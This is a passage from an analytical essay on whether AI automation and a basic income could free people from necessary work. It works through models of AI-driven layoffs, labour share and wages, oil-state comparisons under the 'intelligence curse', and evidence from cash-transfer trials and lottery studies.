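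The record of working hours partly supports this view. Nieswandt reports that American workers have become about five times as productive since 1947, yet most employees still work 40 hours a week or more. Hours had fallen earlier. The full-time week in the United States went from about 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, so it had been shrinking for a century when Keynes was writing. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* dates the end of the decline to the 1980s, and adds that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. Nieswandt credits the earlier reductions to strikes, unions and laws, but these are probably only part of the explanation. A labourer in 1830 who worked 40 hours instead of 69 would have gone hungry, whatever the law allowed. Machines made the shorter week possible, and political pressure secured it for people who could not have bargained for it individually.

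A basic income is also set by law. If the government sends every shoemaker $15,000 a year, one who wants a four-hour day can take a part-time job, or leave, without her employer having to reduce everyone's hours at the same pay. Some will want the extra money and keep working full time, as many people with adequate incomes do now. The objection from competition is therefore a good reason not to expect automation to free anyone by itself, but it counts for much less against automation combined with an unconditional payment.

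The factory also keeps its 100 workers only because the robot cannot finish a shoe. If it could, the owner would make 4,000 pairs with no workers. The final six minutes are a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, and Nieswandt's conclusion that jobs will last depends on such bottlenecks lasting.

She replies that whole occupations have vanished before without permanent mass unemployment. In 1800 about 60% of the French population worked in farming, and today about 3% do. She also cites what she took to be the consensus among researchers, that AI would stay limited to narrow and repetitive tasks. That was reasonable to believe in 2020, but it no longer is. Amodei writes that in only four years AI went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The history of farming is reassuring only if people are better than machines at whatever new jobs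 come along.

Nieswandt also considers a world where machines do all the work and remain in private hands. The owners would then have to fund the basic income their former workers spent on the owners' shoes, so they "might just as well give away" the shoes. The owners would bear the cost either way, but cash lets people buy things other than shoes, and a tax spreads the cost among all owners instead of leaving it to those who choose to give. Why owners would keep paying is a separate problem.

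### What machines do in 2026

French farming shows that a society can automate most of a necessary job while people still have to work. Machines now do most of the work of growing grain, but the ploughmen's descendants work in offices, hospitals and warehouses because they need the wages. The extra output reached them as pay for other jobs rather than as an income they could live on without working.

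As of late 2026, AI has made the most progress in office work. Besides code, Amodei mentions gains in finance, law and translation. Growiec and colleagues judge that the economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, partly because firms are slow to adopt the tools and reorganise around them. Unemployment of 6.2% in the EU and about 4.9% worldwide is consistent with this.

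The forecast for Germany is also modest. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Andrea Nahles, the head of the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, with business services, banking and insurance among the hardest hit. She expects a similar number of new jobs to appear. Germany has roughly 46 million people in work, so the losses would be less than 2% of jobs over the whole period, or about 53,000 a year. A forecast like this depends heavily on how fast AI improves, which the forecasters could easily have underestimated.

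Manual work has changed much less:

- **Cleaning:** Machines scrub the open floors of warehouses and airports. People still clean most of the toilets, stairs and hospital rooms.
- **Care:** A hoist can take a patient's weight, but a carer has to fit the sling and calm the patient. Software helps with rotas and notes.
- **Farming:** Combine harvesters cut the grain, and robots milk some of the cows. People pick most of the strawberries and asparagus.
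- **Building:** Excavators and cranes do the heavy lifting, usually with a person at the controls. People still do most of the wiring, plumbing and plastering.

Growiec and colleagues think that human hands may take longer to replace than human brains. So far, AI is much better at making pictures than at cleaning streets. Wilde wanted the opposite, with machines cleaning the streets while people made beautiful things.

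If office work is automated first and displaced workers compete for cleaning and care jobs, the pressure to do necessary jobs could increase for years before automation removes any of them.

### Whether to wait

Some people who accept that automation could end the pressure to work conclude that a full basic income must wait for that automation. Nieswandt attributes this position to Enste, who argues that too many people would stop working if they received a full basic income, so society cannot fund one until most human work is unnecessary.

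Many campaigners reject the link with automation altogether. BIEN's *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), an article from an international network of basic income supporters, argues that the strongest case for the payment never required paid work to disappear. Mureithi cites Kirsten Herrmann of the German organisation Mein Grundeinkommen, who wants people to have a secure income before a labour market crisis. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said the question of basic income deserves serious consideration, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption.

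Enste's worry is about a payment large enough to live on and doesn't apply to every smaller payment. In the town with a hundred cleaners, a payment of $200 a month raised wages, and all the floors still got cleaned. Waiting for automation before introducing a payment may also delay automation, since employers have less reason to buy machines while people who need the money will do the work for low wages.

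A compromise is to let the payment grow with income from machines and other capital. Growiec and colleagues think that a basic income indexed to capital income, and funded by taxing it, is one of the few policies that would still reduce inequality once AI could do every essential task. Suppose the government taxes capital income at 20% and divides the proceeds equally. With output of $90,000 per person and a labour share of 60%, everyone receives $7,200 a year, or $600 a month, which is too little for most people to live on. If the labour share falls to 10%, the payment rises to $16,200 a year at the same tax rate, and the government doesn't have to decide when work has stopped being necessary.

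The index tracks all machine income, though, rather than the automation of necessary jobs. If AI automates office work long before robots can clean hospital wards, the payment could reach $16,200 while hospitals still needed all their cleaners. Hospitals would then have to offer much better pay and shifts to keep their cleaners, and most would need a larger share of the machine income to do it.

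## The view that profits and public support depend on workers being needed

A basic income funded by machines requires owners who make a profit and a government that can make them share it. Some writers think automation could undermine both. Firms that no longer pay wages may run out of customers, and a government that no longer depends on people's work may lose its incentive to look after them. These arguments are in some tension, since the first implies that owners need the public's money and the second that they can manage without the public.

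### Every firm's workers are other firms' customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would keep replacing people with AI if they could all see that it was costing them sales. To answer this, they model an industry in which identical firms share customers equally.

Suppose there are ten such firms, each with 100 workers on $40,000 a year, and AI can do any of the jobs for $12,000. Replacing one worker saves her employer $28,000 a year. She recovers 30% of her lost pay from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend half their income on what the ten firms sell. Her dismissal cuts the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $40,000, or $14,000 a year. Her old employer loses a tenth of that, $1,400, and its nine competitors lose the other $12,600.

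In general form, let *w* be the wage, *c* the cost of the AI, *λ* the share of their income that workers spend in the industry and *η* the share of lost pay that they recover. The saving from automating a job is *s*, and the spending lost is *l*:

- *s* = *w* − *c*
- *l* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × *w*

Firms start with the jobs that are easiest to automate, and the cost of fitting AI to a job rises steadily from zero for the easiest to *k* for the hardest. Each of the industry's *N* firms automates until converting the next job would cost more than the firm itself would gain, which happens at a share (*s* − *l* ÷ *N*) ÷ *k* of its jobs. A single owner of all the firms would count all the lost spending and stop at (*s* − *l*) ÷ *k*. If *k* is $40,000, the ten separate firms each automate 66.5% of their jobs, while a single owner would automate 35%.

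| Share of jobs automated | Change in each firm's yearly profit | Average income of the original workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $40,000 |
| 35% (best for the firms jointly) | +$245,000 | $30,200 |
| 66.5% (what they do separately) | +$47,000 | $21,380 |

All ten firms and their workers would be richer if each firm automated 35% of jobs instead of 66.5%. But a firm that stopped at 35% while its competitors went further would still lose the business of everyone they laid off, and would miss out on the savings they made. Firms that foresee this will still automate 66.5%, because that is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. The gap between 35% and the share that firms choose to automate widens with competition, as two firms would automate 52.5% of jobs and a very large number of firms 70%.

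The firms can even end up worse off than if nobody had invented the AI. Suppose dismissed workers recover none of their lost pay, workers spend everything they earn in the industry, and installing the AI costs nothing. Each job lost then costs the industry $40,000 in sales. A firm that automates the job saves $28,000 and bears only $4,000 of the lost sales, so it automates. When all ten firms do the same, each loses a net $12,000 for every job it automates.

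Falling wages give firms less reason to buy AI, but with the first set of numbers, ten firms stop automating altogether only when the wage has fallen to about $12,435, barely more than the AI costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Pyrrhic resolution because the workers keep their jobs but have little to spend.

They also test six policies. Applied to the ten firms, their formulas give these results:

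| Policy | Share of jobs the firms automate | Share that would be best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Firms hand all their profits to their workers | 63.6% | 35% |
| Retraining, so that workers recover 65% of lost pay | 68.3% | 52.5% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 59.5% | 35% |
| Tax of $12,600 on each automated job | 35% | 35% |

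The tax on automated jobs works because it charges a firm for exactly the sales its competitors lose when it automates. A proportional tax on profits would not change a firm's decision, because the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. The agreement among five firms to limit automation would probably collapse, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

A basic income fails for a similar reason. The worker receives it whether or not her employer dismisses her, so her dismissal takes just as much spending out of the industry as before. A benefit paid only to dismissed workers would reduce that loss. For Rosa the cleaner, the basic income did better, because a benefit that she lost on taking a job raised her reservation wage more. The model fixes wages in advance, so it leaves out the possibility that a basic income makes people hold out for higher pay and gives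 firms more reason to automate.

The winning policy also has a drawback. A tax on every automated job would apply to machines that clean hospital floors as well as software that replaces clerks. A government that aims to free people from necessary jobs would want to exempt the cleaning machines, or even subsidise them.

### Where the money goes

I think the argument is much weaker for a whole economy than for one industry. When the worker stops receiving her $40,000, her employer keeps $28,000 as profit and pays $12,000 to the AI supplier. In the basic version of the model, none of that money comes back to the ten firms. But the supplier pays engineers, chip makers and electricity companies, and the firms' owners buy houses, holidays and shares. Total spending falls only if the people who now receive the $40,000 spend less of it than she did.

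Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to include owners' spending and find that it helps least where the damage is worst. In the harsh case, owners who spent all their savings in the industry would put back $28,000 for each $40,000 lost. That is correct for one industry, but the other $12,000 goes to the AI supplier as income. If a country rents its AI from abroad, that money leaves the country unless foreigners spend it on its exports, and most countries could be in that position.

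People dismissed in one industry buy less from all the others, so the two economists think that looking at a single industry understates the problem. But the profits spread across industries in the same way.

Rich people do save more of each extra dollar than workers. If their savings pay for data centres, power stations and housing, builders and manufacturers receive the money and little spending is lost. If the rich hold the money instead of investing it, sales fall and the economy slumps. Governments can counter this, for example by cutting interest rates or sending people money. A basic income helps here, even though it failed to slow automation, because it moves money from people who would have saved it to people who will spend it. It also raises the firms' profits in the model.

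Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, because ordinary models of competition predict that cheaper production raises profits. They accept that layoffs are not yet large enough for this to show. They mention that Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive expected most companies to follow.

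### Wages can rise while the labour share falls

The customers may also keep earning. The hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so it rises even when the labour share falls if growth in output per hour more than offsets the fall.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is the usual case. They show that, for a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at one particular labour share. Automation raises wages when the labour share is above that level and lowers them when it is below. They estimate that all twelve rich countries they studied are above it. In the United States, they estimate, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage, and the falling labour share accounts for about 16% of wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

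The general argument is sound, but the estimates are shaky. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1% rise in the labour share changes wages by about 1 − *λ* × ln(*k*) per cent, where *λ* is here the labour share and *k* is the capital behind each hour of work. With a labour share of 0.6 and $250 of capital per hour, the change is −2.3%, so a falling share raises wages. If the same capital is written as 0.25 thousand dollars, the change is +1.8%, so a falling share lowers wages. Re-estimating the full formula in thousands might give a different result, but a finding about wages shouldn't depend on the unit used to measure capital.

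Autor and Kausik add that wages would suffer if the labour share fell because firms had gained market power, and that a higher average wage can hide losses for many workers. Their theory also implies that wages are zero when the labour share is zero, which matters more for a heavily automated economy than their estimates do.

### Governments that do not need their people

If owners' spending can replace that of wage earners, profits survive. In that case bakeries close, yacht builders expand, and firms sell to owners, governments and each other. But workers lose another reason for others to care about them, because firms no longer need them as customers. The second argument starts from this loss.

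*Forging a new AGI social contract*, an essay on the politics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes the modern social contract as a bargain in which citizens give their labour and part of their earnings in return for protection and economic security. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago asks what happens to such a bargain when one side has nothing left that the other wants. He defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

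In his account, powerful people and organisations look after ordinary people because ordinary people produce income for them, through taxes or profits, and can threaten them, through votes or revolt. He quotes the writer Rudolf Laine, who argued that since the industrial revolution states have needed skilled workers and a prosperous middle class, so they have had reason to build schools and allow a good deal of freedom. Once AI does the work, a school no longer pays for itself. Tax revenue comes from a few AI companies and the firms that use their systems, so a finance minister has to please them.

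Drago would conclude that the curse had arrived if governments came to rely on a few companies as heavily as some now rely on oil. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5% in the United States.

He also doubts that a single country could solve the problem by introducing a basic income, because taxing its AI companies would let foreign competitors pull ahead. Whether they would depends on how much of the taxed money the companies would have spent on improving their AI. A tax on owners' personal spending wouldn't slow research much.

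### What oil states do with the money

Oil already gives some governments a large income that does not come from their citizens' work. Poverty and bad government often follow, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago's most extreme example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of minerals in the ground. But unmined minerals bring in no revenue, and decades of war would have made the country poor anyway. States that have sold a lot of oil are better evidence.

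Norway, Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea have treated their people very differently. The figures below are approximate. The last column shows each country's score for political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation, where 100 is the freest.

| | National income per resident | Public jobs | Freedom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $87,000 | 3 in 10 workers | 99 |
| Kuwait | $32,000 | 8 in 10 working citizens | 30 |
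| Equatorial Guinea | $7,000 | few outside the security forces | 5 |

Norway is the most encouraging case, and the one Autor and Kausik cite. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. It aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year, or more than $10,000 a person, which people receive as public services. But Norway had been a democracy with votes for all adults for over fifty years when it found its oil. Its government also depends on people who work, because the fund covers only about a quarter of the budget and taxes cover most of the rest. So Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall well, but it is weak evidence about a state that no longer needs its taxpayers.

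Kuwait comes closer to that. Oil provides most of the government's revenue, individuals pay no income tax, and the state shares the money largely by giving citizens undemanding jobs. Kuwaitis therefore live well although the economy hardly needs their work, contrary to what Drago's argument predicts. They have less say in government since the emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but the state kept paying their salaries. Foreigners, about 70% of the population, do most of the necessary jobs and generally need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country, so Kuwait still relies on pressure to work even though it has greatly reduced that pressure for its citizens.

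In Equatorial Guinea, a small group around the president keeps the money from natural resources. Drago quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the country with Oman. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was 263 in 1971 and still 109 in 2010.

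Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers think they must do to stay in power. Oman's sultan spent his first years fighting an armed rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to want a contented population. This fits the second half of Drago's theory, in which people matter because they can cause trouble. But it suggests that people whose labour is worthless can still get schools and hospitals if their rulers fear them.

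AI could weaken that protection as well. A dictator needs soldiers and police, who have families and may refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did the policing, he would need far fewer people to stay loyal. No oil state has been in that position, so the analogy with oil states probably understates this danger, though it is probably too pessimistic on the other points.

### What people would still have to sell

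Economists often reply that people will always have something to offer, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can clean four hospital wards or write 20 reports, and a person can clean one ward or write one report. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each ward it cleans, while a person gives up only one. As long as machine time is scarce, more gets done if people clean and the machine writes.

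The same calculation limits the cleaner's wage. An hour of her work is worth up to five reports to the machine's owner, so if a report sells for $2, he will pay her up to $10 an hour. Now suppose there are so many machines that a report sells for 20 cents. She still has a comparative advantage in cleaning, but he will pay her at most $1 an hour. In an eight-hour day she would earn at most $8, which isn't enough to live on if she needs $20 a day for food and rent.

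Her wage might still be enough if machines made food and housing cheaper too. But some costs may not fall, because growing food takes land and energy, and data centres compete for both. That competition is also the weakness in Restrepo's argument that AI would not lower total wages. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse in 1960 could pull a cart as well as one in 1920, but most owners no longer found the work worth the price of the feed.

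Comparative advantage also doesn't increase workers' bargaining power. If the cleaner earning $8 a day goes on strike, the owner of the machines loses only about $8 a day.

### Votes without work

Unlike horses, people can vote, and Drago accepts that in healthy democracies "the ballot box could beat the intelligence curse", though he thinks governments are not ready. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) say the pessimistic view is perhaps too fatalistic. They point out that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers do not value highly, including disabled people and especially the old.

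Pensions are weaker evidence than they seem that a society will support people whose work it doesn't need. Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. People who own robots would not expect to end up without them. Support for people disabled from birth is better evidence, because rich democracies pay it even though most taxpayers will never claim it.

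Trammell and Ho also see why people worry. Democracy and the welfare state developed after the industrial revolution, when factories brought workers together in cities, literacy helped them organise, and a strike could stop production. Kalecki expected full employment to make workers more assertive. Automation could make them less assertive well before machines can do everything, by refilling what Marx called the reserve army of the unemployed. People may then keep their votes but lose the strikes, unions and union money that have helped them use those votes.

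Owners also face a risk, because a majority that no longer made a living under private ownership could vote to tax or nationalise the machines. An owner who expects this may support a generous payment as the cheaper option, or may try to prevent such a vote. There are examples of both responses in the oil states.

### A payment or a share

If the danger is that someone will one day stop the payments, it matters who owns the machines. Sam Altman's proposed public wealth fund would hold for citizens "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", as he put it in an interview quoted in Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026).

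Trammell and Ho put the main proposals in order of how much control people get over the capital that supports them:

| Arrangement | Who controls the capital | What people can do if the money is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | The owners | Hope |
| Basic income | The owners, subject to tax and law | Vote |
| Public wealth fund | The government, as a shareholder | Vote, and have the government use its shares |
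| Personal shares | Each citizen | Vote as citizens and as shareholders |
| Shares with "kill switches" | Each citizen | Switch off some of the machines |

The last proposal is deliberately extreme. Trammell and Ho use it to show what would replace a strike, since people whose labour nobody needs can't stop production by refusing to work. Unlike a tax, a fund or a personal share still pays out if the company moves abroad.

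The security of a public fund depends on politics. Alaska's fund, built from oil revenue, pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand.

Personal shares are harder for a government to take away, but their owners can sell them. In 1992 Russia gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs for very little, and managers and a few investors ended up with much of Russian industry. A government could restrict sales, as Trammell and Ho note, but then people could not sell their shares in an emergency.

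Paying people an income from a share of capital would also take much more wealth than the word "share" suggests. At a 4% return, an income of $15,000 a year requires $375,000 of capital per person, or about $128 trillion for all Americans. That is perhaps 70% of what American households now own, net of debts. AI might multiply the nation's wealth enough to make this possible. Until then, any share a government could realistically hand out would pay a few hundred dollars a year, whereas a basic income can pay a larger sum immediately out of taxes.

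Trammell and Ho raise the objection that people who want shares could buy them with a basic income. Their reasons for having the government provide shares anyway are that people may save too little, that a large fund can invest more cheaply than a small saver, and that widespread ownership protects everyone from the political power of a few. The last reason seems to me the strongest, because a person who spends her whole payment on rent is choosing sensibly for herself, but if millions do the same, a few people end up owning the machines.

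In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies separately for welfare and resilience and for agency and democratic empowerment. They also consider feasibility and whether each policy would hold up across different scenarios. The essay was written for the DeepMind Institute, a discussion platform that Google researchers started. Separating welfare from agency is useful because people can have one without much of the other, as Kuwaiti citizens have a good deal of welfare but little agency. Similarly, a basic income helps someone who has just lost her job more than a small shareholding would, but does less to ensure that the money is still coming in thirty years later.

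Google DeepMind has also published *Economic Policy for AGI*, a research paper that used an automated, multi-agent method to compare 24 measures. It favors cash payments through a negative income tax, which pays people less as they earn more. The policy framework that accompanies Amodei's essay lists sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing alongside basic income, and Anthropic says it is less certain about what to do if unemployment becomes extreme.

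A dividend of $200 a month that Rosa can count on raises her reservation wage as much as a basic income of $200 a month, so which one she gets hardly matters for her decision about the night shift. The two differ in what happens if the government or the owners change their minds. Workers are in a better position to insist on ownership while firms still need them.

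## Do people stop working when they receive money without conditions?

Townsend and Van Parijs both think that money without conditions makes people less willing to take a bad job. They disagree about how large this effect is and what happens next. Researchers have measured the size of the effect in trials, among lottery winners, and in places where everyone gets a dividend.

### Payments that shrink as people earn

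The oldest trials mixed two effects. Suppose the government guaranteed Rosa $1,000 a month but took back 50 cents for every dollar she earned. If she worked 80 hours at $12, she would earn $960 and lose $480 of the payment, so she would gain only $6 for each hour of cleaning. The payment would make her richer, which is the income effect, but the reduction would also give her less reason to work. If she cut her hours, nobody could tell which effect was the cause.

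Between 1968 and 1982 the US government tested payments of this kind, called a negative income tax, in four experiments: in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; in rural Iowa and North Carolina; in Gary, Indiana; and in Seattle and Denver. The experiments had 8,700 participants, according to Corinth and Mayhew (2026), *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. Officials assigned families at random to a payment plan or a control group, usually for three years and sometimes for five.

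The economist Philip Robins averaged the results in 1985. Husbands cut their working year by about two full-time weeks, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. The cut was about 5% of husbands' hours but around a fifth of wives', because wives worked fewer hours to begin with.

Part of the drop was probably not real. Families received smaller payments when they reported more earnings, and researchers who checked employers' records in Gary found that some of the missing work had gone unreported. The short duration also distorted the results, as the economist Charles Metcalf pointed out in 1973. A family that knows the money will stop in three years feels only slightly richer, so a short trial understates how much extra income reduces work. But during those three years an hour off costs the family half as much in lost income as usual, which makes it a good time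 to finish school or stay home with a baby. A short trial therefore overstates how much the lower reward for working reduces work.

Canada's Mincome experiment, in Manitoba from 1974 to 1979, had a similar design. In Winnipeg, where the experiment assigned families at random, Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson found that hours fell by only about 1% for men, 3% for wives and 5% for single women.

In Finland's trial of 2017–18, the benefits agency picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and paid them €560 a month, about as much as their existing benefit. They could keep the money if they found work, and they didn't have to show that they were looking. They gained much more from taking a job than before, but they were hardly richer, so the trial is weak evidence on whether extra income makes people work less. In the first year they worked about as much as other unemployed people. In the second they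 worked about six days more, but the government had tightened the rules for everyone else that year, so the payment may not be the reason. The trial does suggest that money has little effect, in either direction, on how much some unemployed people work, perhaps because they are in poor health or nobody will hire them.

### Lottery winners

A lottery prize goes to people by chance, comes without conditions, and doesn't shrink as the winner earns more. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used tax records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. People who buy more tickets win more often and may differ in other ways, so the researchers compared players only with others who had the same chance of winning the same prize.

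A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, cut a winner's yearly earnings before tax by about 5.5%. The fall began almost at once and lasted at least ten years. Most of it came from winners working 1.3 fewer hours a week, a drop of 4%. About two winners in a hundred stopped working, though this effect faded after five years.

Some of these winners received something close to a lifelong basic income. One Swedish scratch card pays 10,000 to 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years, and Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' responses fitted the same pattern whether the prize came as a lump sum or in instalments. At 2% interest, the smallest instalment, 10,000 kronor (about $1,400) a month, paid for 25 years is equivalent to a lump sum of about 2.3 million kronor. If people responded as winners did on average, it would cut their earnings by about 13%, and four or five more people in a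 hundred would stop working. The instalment is about 70% of what a typical Swede had to live on in 2000. If the calculation is roughly right, most people guaranteed that much money for most of their working lives would keep working, but somewhat less.

American lottery winners cut their earnings about twice as much as Swedish winners. According to Corinth and Mayhew, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) found that American winners earned 52 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income. The Swedish figure is about 24 öre per krona if a winner spreads the prize over 30 years at 2% interest. For each 100 kronor she won, she would have about 4.5 kronor a year and earn about 1.07 kronor a year less. One reason for the difference may be that richer households in the American study cut their earnings more, so big earners had a larger influence on the average. The American figure is therefore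 probably too high for a poor household.

### A thousand dollars a month

Lottery winners are older than most workers, and their prizes aren't payments promised by a government or a charity. The largest recent trial of monthly cash in the United States enrolled the kind of people such a policy would probably reach. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results of the trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund. Two charities in Texas and Illinois enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low to middling household incomes. From November 2020 to October 2023, they paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month. The other 2,000 got $50 a month, partly to keep them answering questions, and 96% were still answering near the end.

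In the control group, 63% of people had a job, and the share was 4.1 percentage points lower among those who received $1,000. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, out of 30, and earned about $1,800 a year less, or about 5%. Their partners cut their hours by about the same amount. For each dollar paid, the recipient's income from other sources fell by 16 cents and the household's by 28 cents.

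Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare or looking for work. Unemployed recipients took 0.8 months longer than the usual 7.8 months to find a job. The effects grew during the trial, but after the payments stopped, the gap in employment shrank and was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The German trial produced a smaller response. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 with 1,580 who didn't. (DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* gives 122 recipients for the whole project.) All participants in the labour study were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, and hardly any had been out of work for long. Recipients were as likely as the others to have a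 job. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less, but with so few people that could be chance. A few switched from full-time to part-time work, and slightly more were in training. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues) reports that recipients saved about a third of the money, so they may have been making it last beyond the three years.

Supporters often cite the many smaller American pilots. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 in the past decade. Corinth and Mayhew, of the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, used a narrower definition and found 122, of which 30 assigned people at random and published results on employment. The payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average, but results from individual pilots ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.

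Chance could produce most of that spread, because half of these pilots paid 151 people or fewer. If half the people in each of two groups of 150 have jobs, chance alone will often make the groups' employment rates differ by up to 11 points. The average pilot also lost touch with 37% of its participants, which widens the margin of error and may leave out people whose lives went badly. The four pilots with at least 500 recipients deserve much more weight. Employment fell by 3.2 points on average in those four, although the biggest, in Los Angeles, lost touch with 55% of its sample.

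The pilots reported so far in 2026 add little evidence on whether recipients work less. *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that 53 tenants near Boston received the money for a year, and that everyone who had been behind on rent caught up. *ITSA Newsletter* (Santens, 2026), a basic income campaigner's bulletin, reports that a pilot in nearby Somerville raised incomes by more than the payments, which could mean that recipients worked more or that they claimed other support. *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (Marketplace, 2026) follows people who got about $1,300 a month in Google-funded pilots near San Francisco, including one who used it to house her mother and sister while she was at college.

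This year a charity programme called the AI Dividend began paying $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 people who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI (BIEN, 2026). BIEN says the programme doesn't meet its definition of a basic income. The payments may help the people who receive them, but the programme is too small to measure an effect on work. Even with a control group of 50, chance could produce a difference in employment of 20 percentage points.

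### The results on one scale

The table converts each result into the change in work that goes with a 10% rise in income. A result of −1.6% means that someone with an income of $30,000 who received another $3,000 a year would work 1.6% less.

| Study | Payment | Change in work | Change for 10% more income |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax, 1968–82 | 3 to 5 years, with taper | Hours: husbands −5%, wives about −20% | No clean figure |
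| Mincome, Winnipeg | 3 years, with taper | Hours: men −1%, wives −3%, single women −5% | No clean figure |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2 years, in place of a similar benefit | Days worked: no change in first year | No clean figure |
| Swedish lotteries | Lump sum, or 10 to 50 years | After-tax earnings −3.6% for 21% more lifetime income | −1.7% |
| US lotteries | Mostly large prizes | Earnings −52 cents per extra dollar | About −5% |
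| Alaska's dividend | Every year, no end date | Employment: no change in one study, a fall in another | 0 to −1.8% |
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month, 3 years | Hours −4.3% | −1.6% |
| Germany | €1,200 a month, 3 years | Hours −3.6% | −0.6% |
| Four largest US pilots | Under 1 year to 3 years | Employment −3.2 points | −1.8% |
| 23 smaller US pilots | Mostly 1 to 2 years | Employment up slightly | +0.7% |

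The figure for American lottery winners is based on the assumption that earnings make up nearly all of a household's income. The pilot in Texas and Illinois is one of the four largest.

Most of the more reliable results lie between no change in work and a fall of about 2%. The German and American trials reported different results, but the true effects may be the same because their margins of error overlap. The German range runs from a fall of 1.4% to a small rise, and the American range from almost no change to a fall of 3.1%.

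The German participants all lived alone and nearly all had jobs, whereas only 58% of the American participants had a job when the trial began. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that many low-paid American jobs don't let people choose their hours. Workers who want a bit more time off may have to quit, as Rosa did when the firm offered her all 80 hours or none.

Estimates also depend on how researchers measure work. In Texas and Illinois, recipients' own answers implied that employment fell by 2.3 percentage points. Employers' reports to the state, available for about two-thirds of participants, implied a fall of 6.6 points. The 4.1-point estimate combines the two sources. Two studies of an American tax credit for parents of newborns disagree even more. One found that 6% of mothers stopped work within three months, while the other, which used tax records, found no effect.

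The duration of payments matters less than economists expected. If the recipients in Texas and Illinois had spread the money over their lives, they would have saved about 90% of it, spent only about $95 more a month, and hardly changed their working hours. Instead they spent nearly all of it as it came. Taking this into account, Vivalt and colleagues found that the response per dollar was close to that of lottery winners, which is some reason to think that three-year trials can be informative about longer payments. Among the American pilots, Corinth and Mayhew found no sign that larger payments relative to income reduced employment more, though the results are so noisy that such a pattern could easily be missed.

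### For life, and for everybody

Someone who receives $1,000 a month for three years still has to think about her job in year four, because if she quits, she loses her seniority and perhaps her skills. Someone who receives the same payment for life can retire at 55, train for ten years, or never start a career she dislikes. The Swedish lottery prizes paid in instalments come closest to a lifetime payment, but the average winner in that study was 48 and had already chosen a career. No lottery study shows what an 18-year-old would do if she had always known the money was coming.

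A trial also doesn't change pay. If 1,000 people among several million want shorter hours, employers can hire others at the same wage. If everyone gets the money, employers can't replace the lost hours this way, so pay rises. For example, the payment might make people want to work 5% fewer hours at today's pay. If each 1% rise in pay makes workers offer 0.25% more hours and employers want 0.5% fewer, pay has to rise by about 6.7%, and hours fall by 3.3% instead of 5%. A trial would therefore overstate the fall in work and miss the rise in pay. It would also miss the effect of the taxes that fund the payment, which can reduce hours further.

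Whether a recipient keeps working also depends on what the people around her do. In a trial, her friends and colleagues still go to work. If half of them had left their jobs, she might feel freer to leave hers, or she might find the days dull and go back to work.

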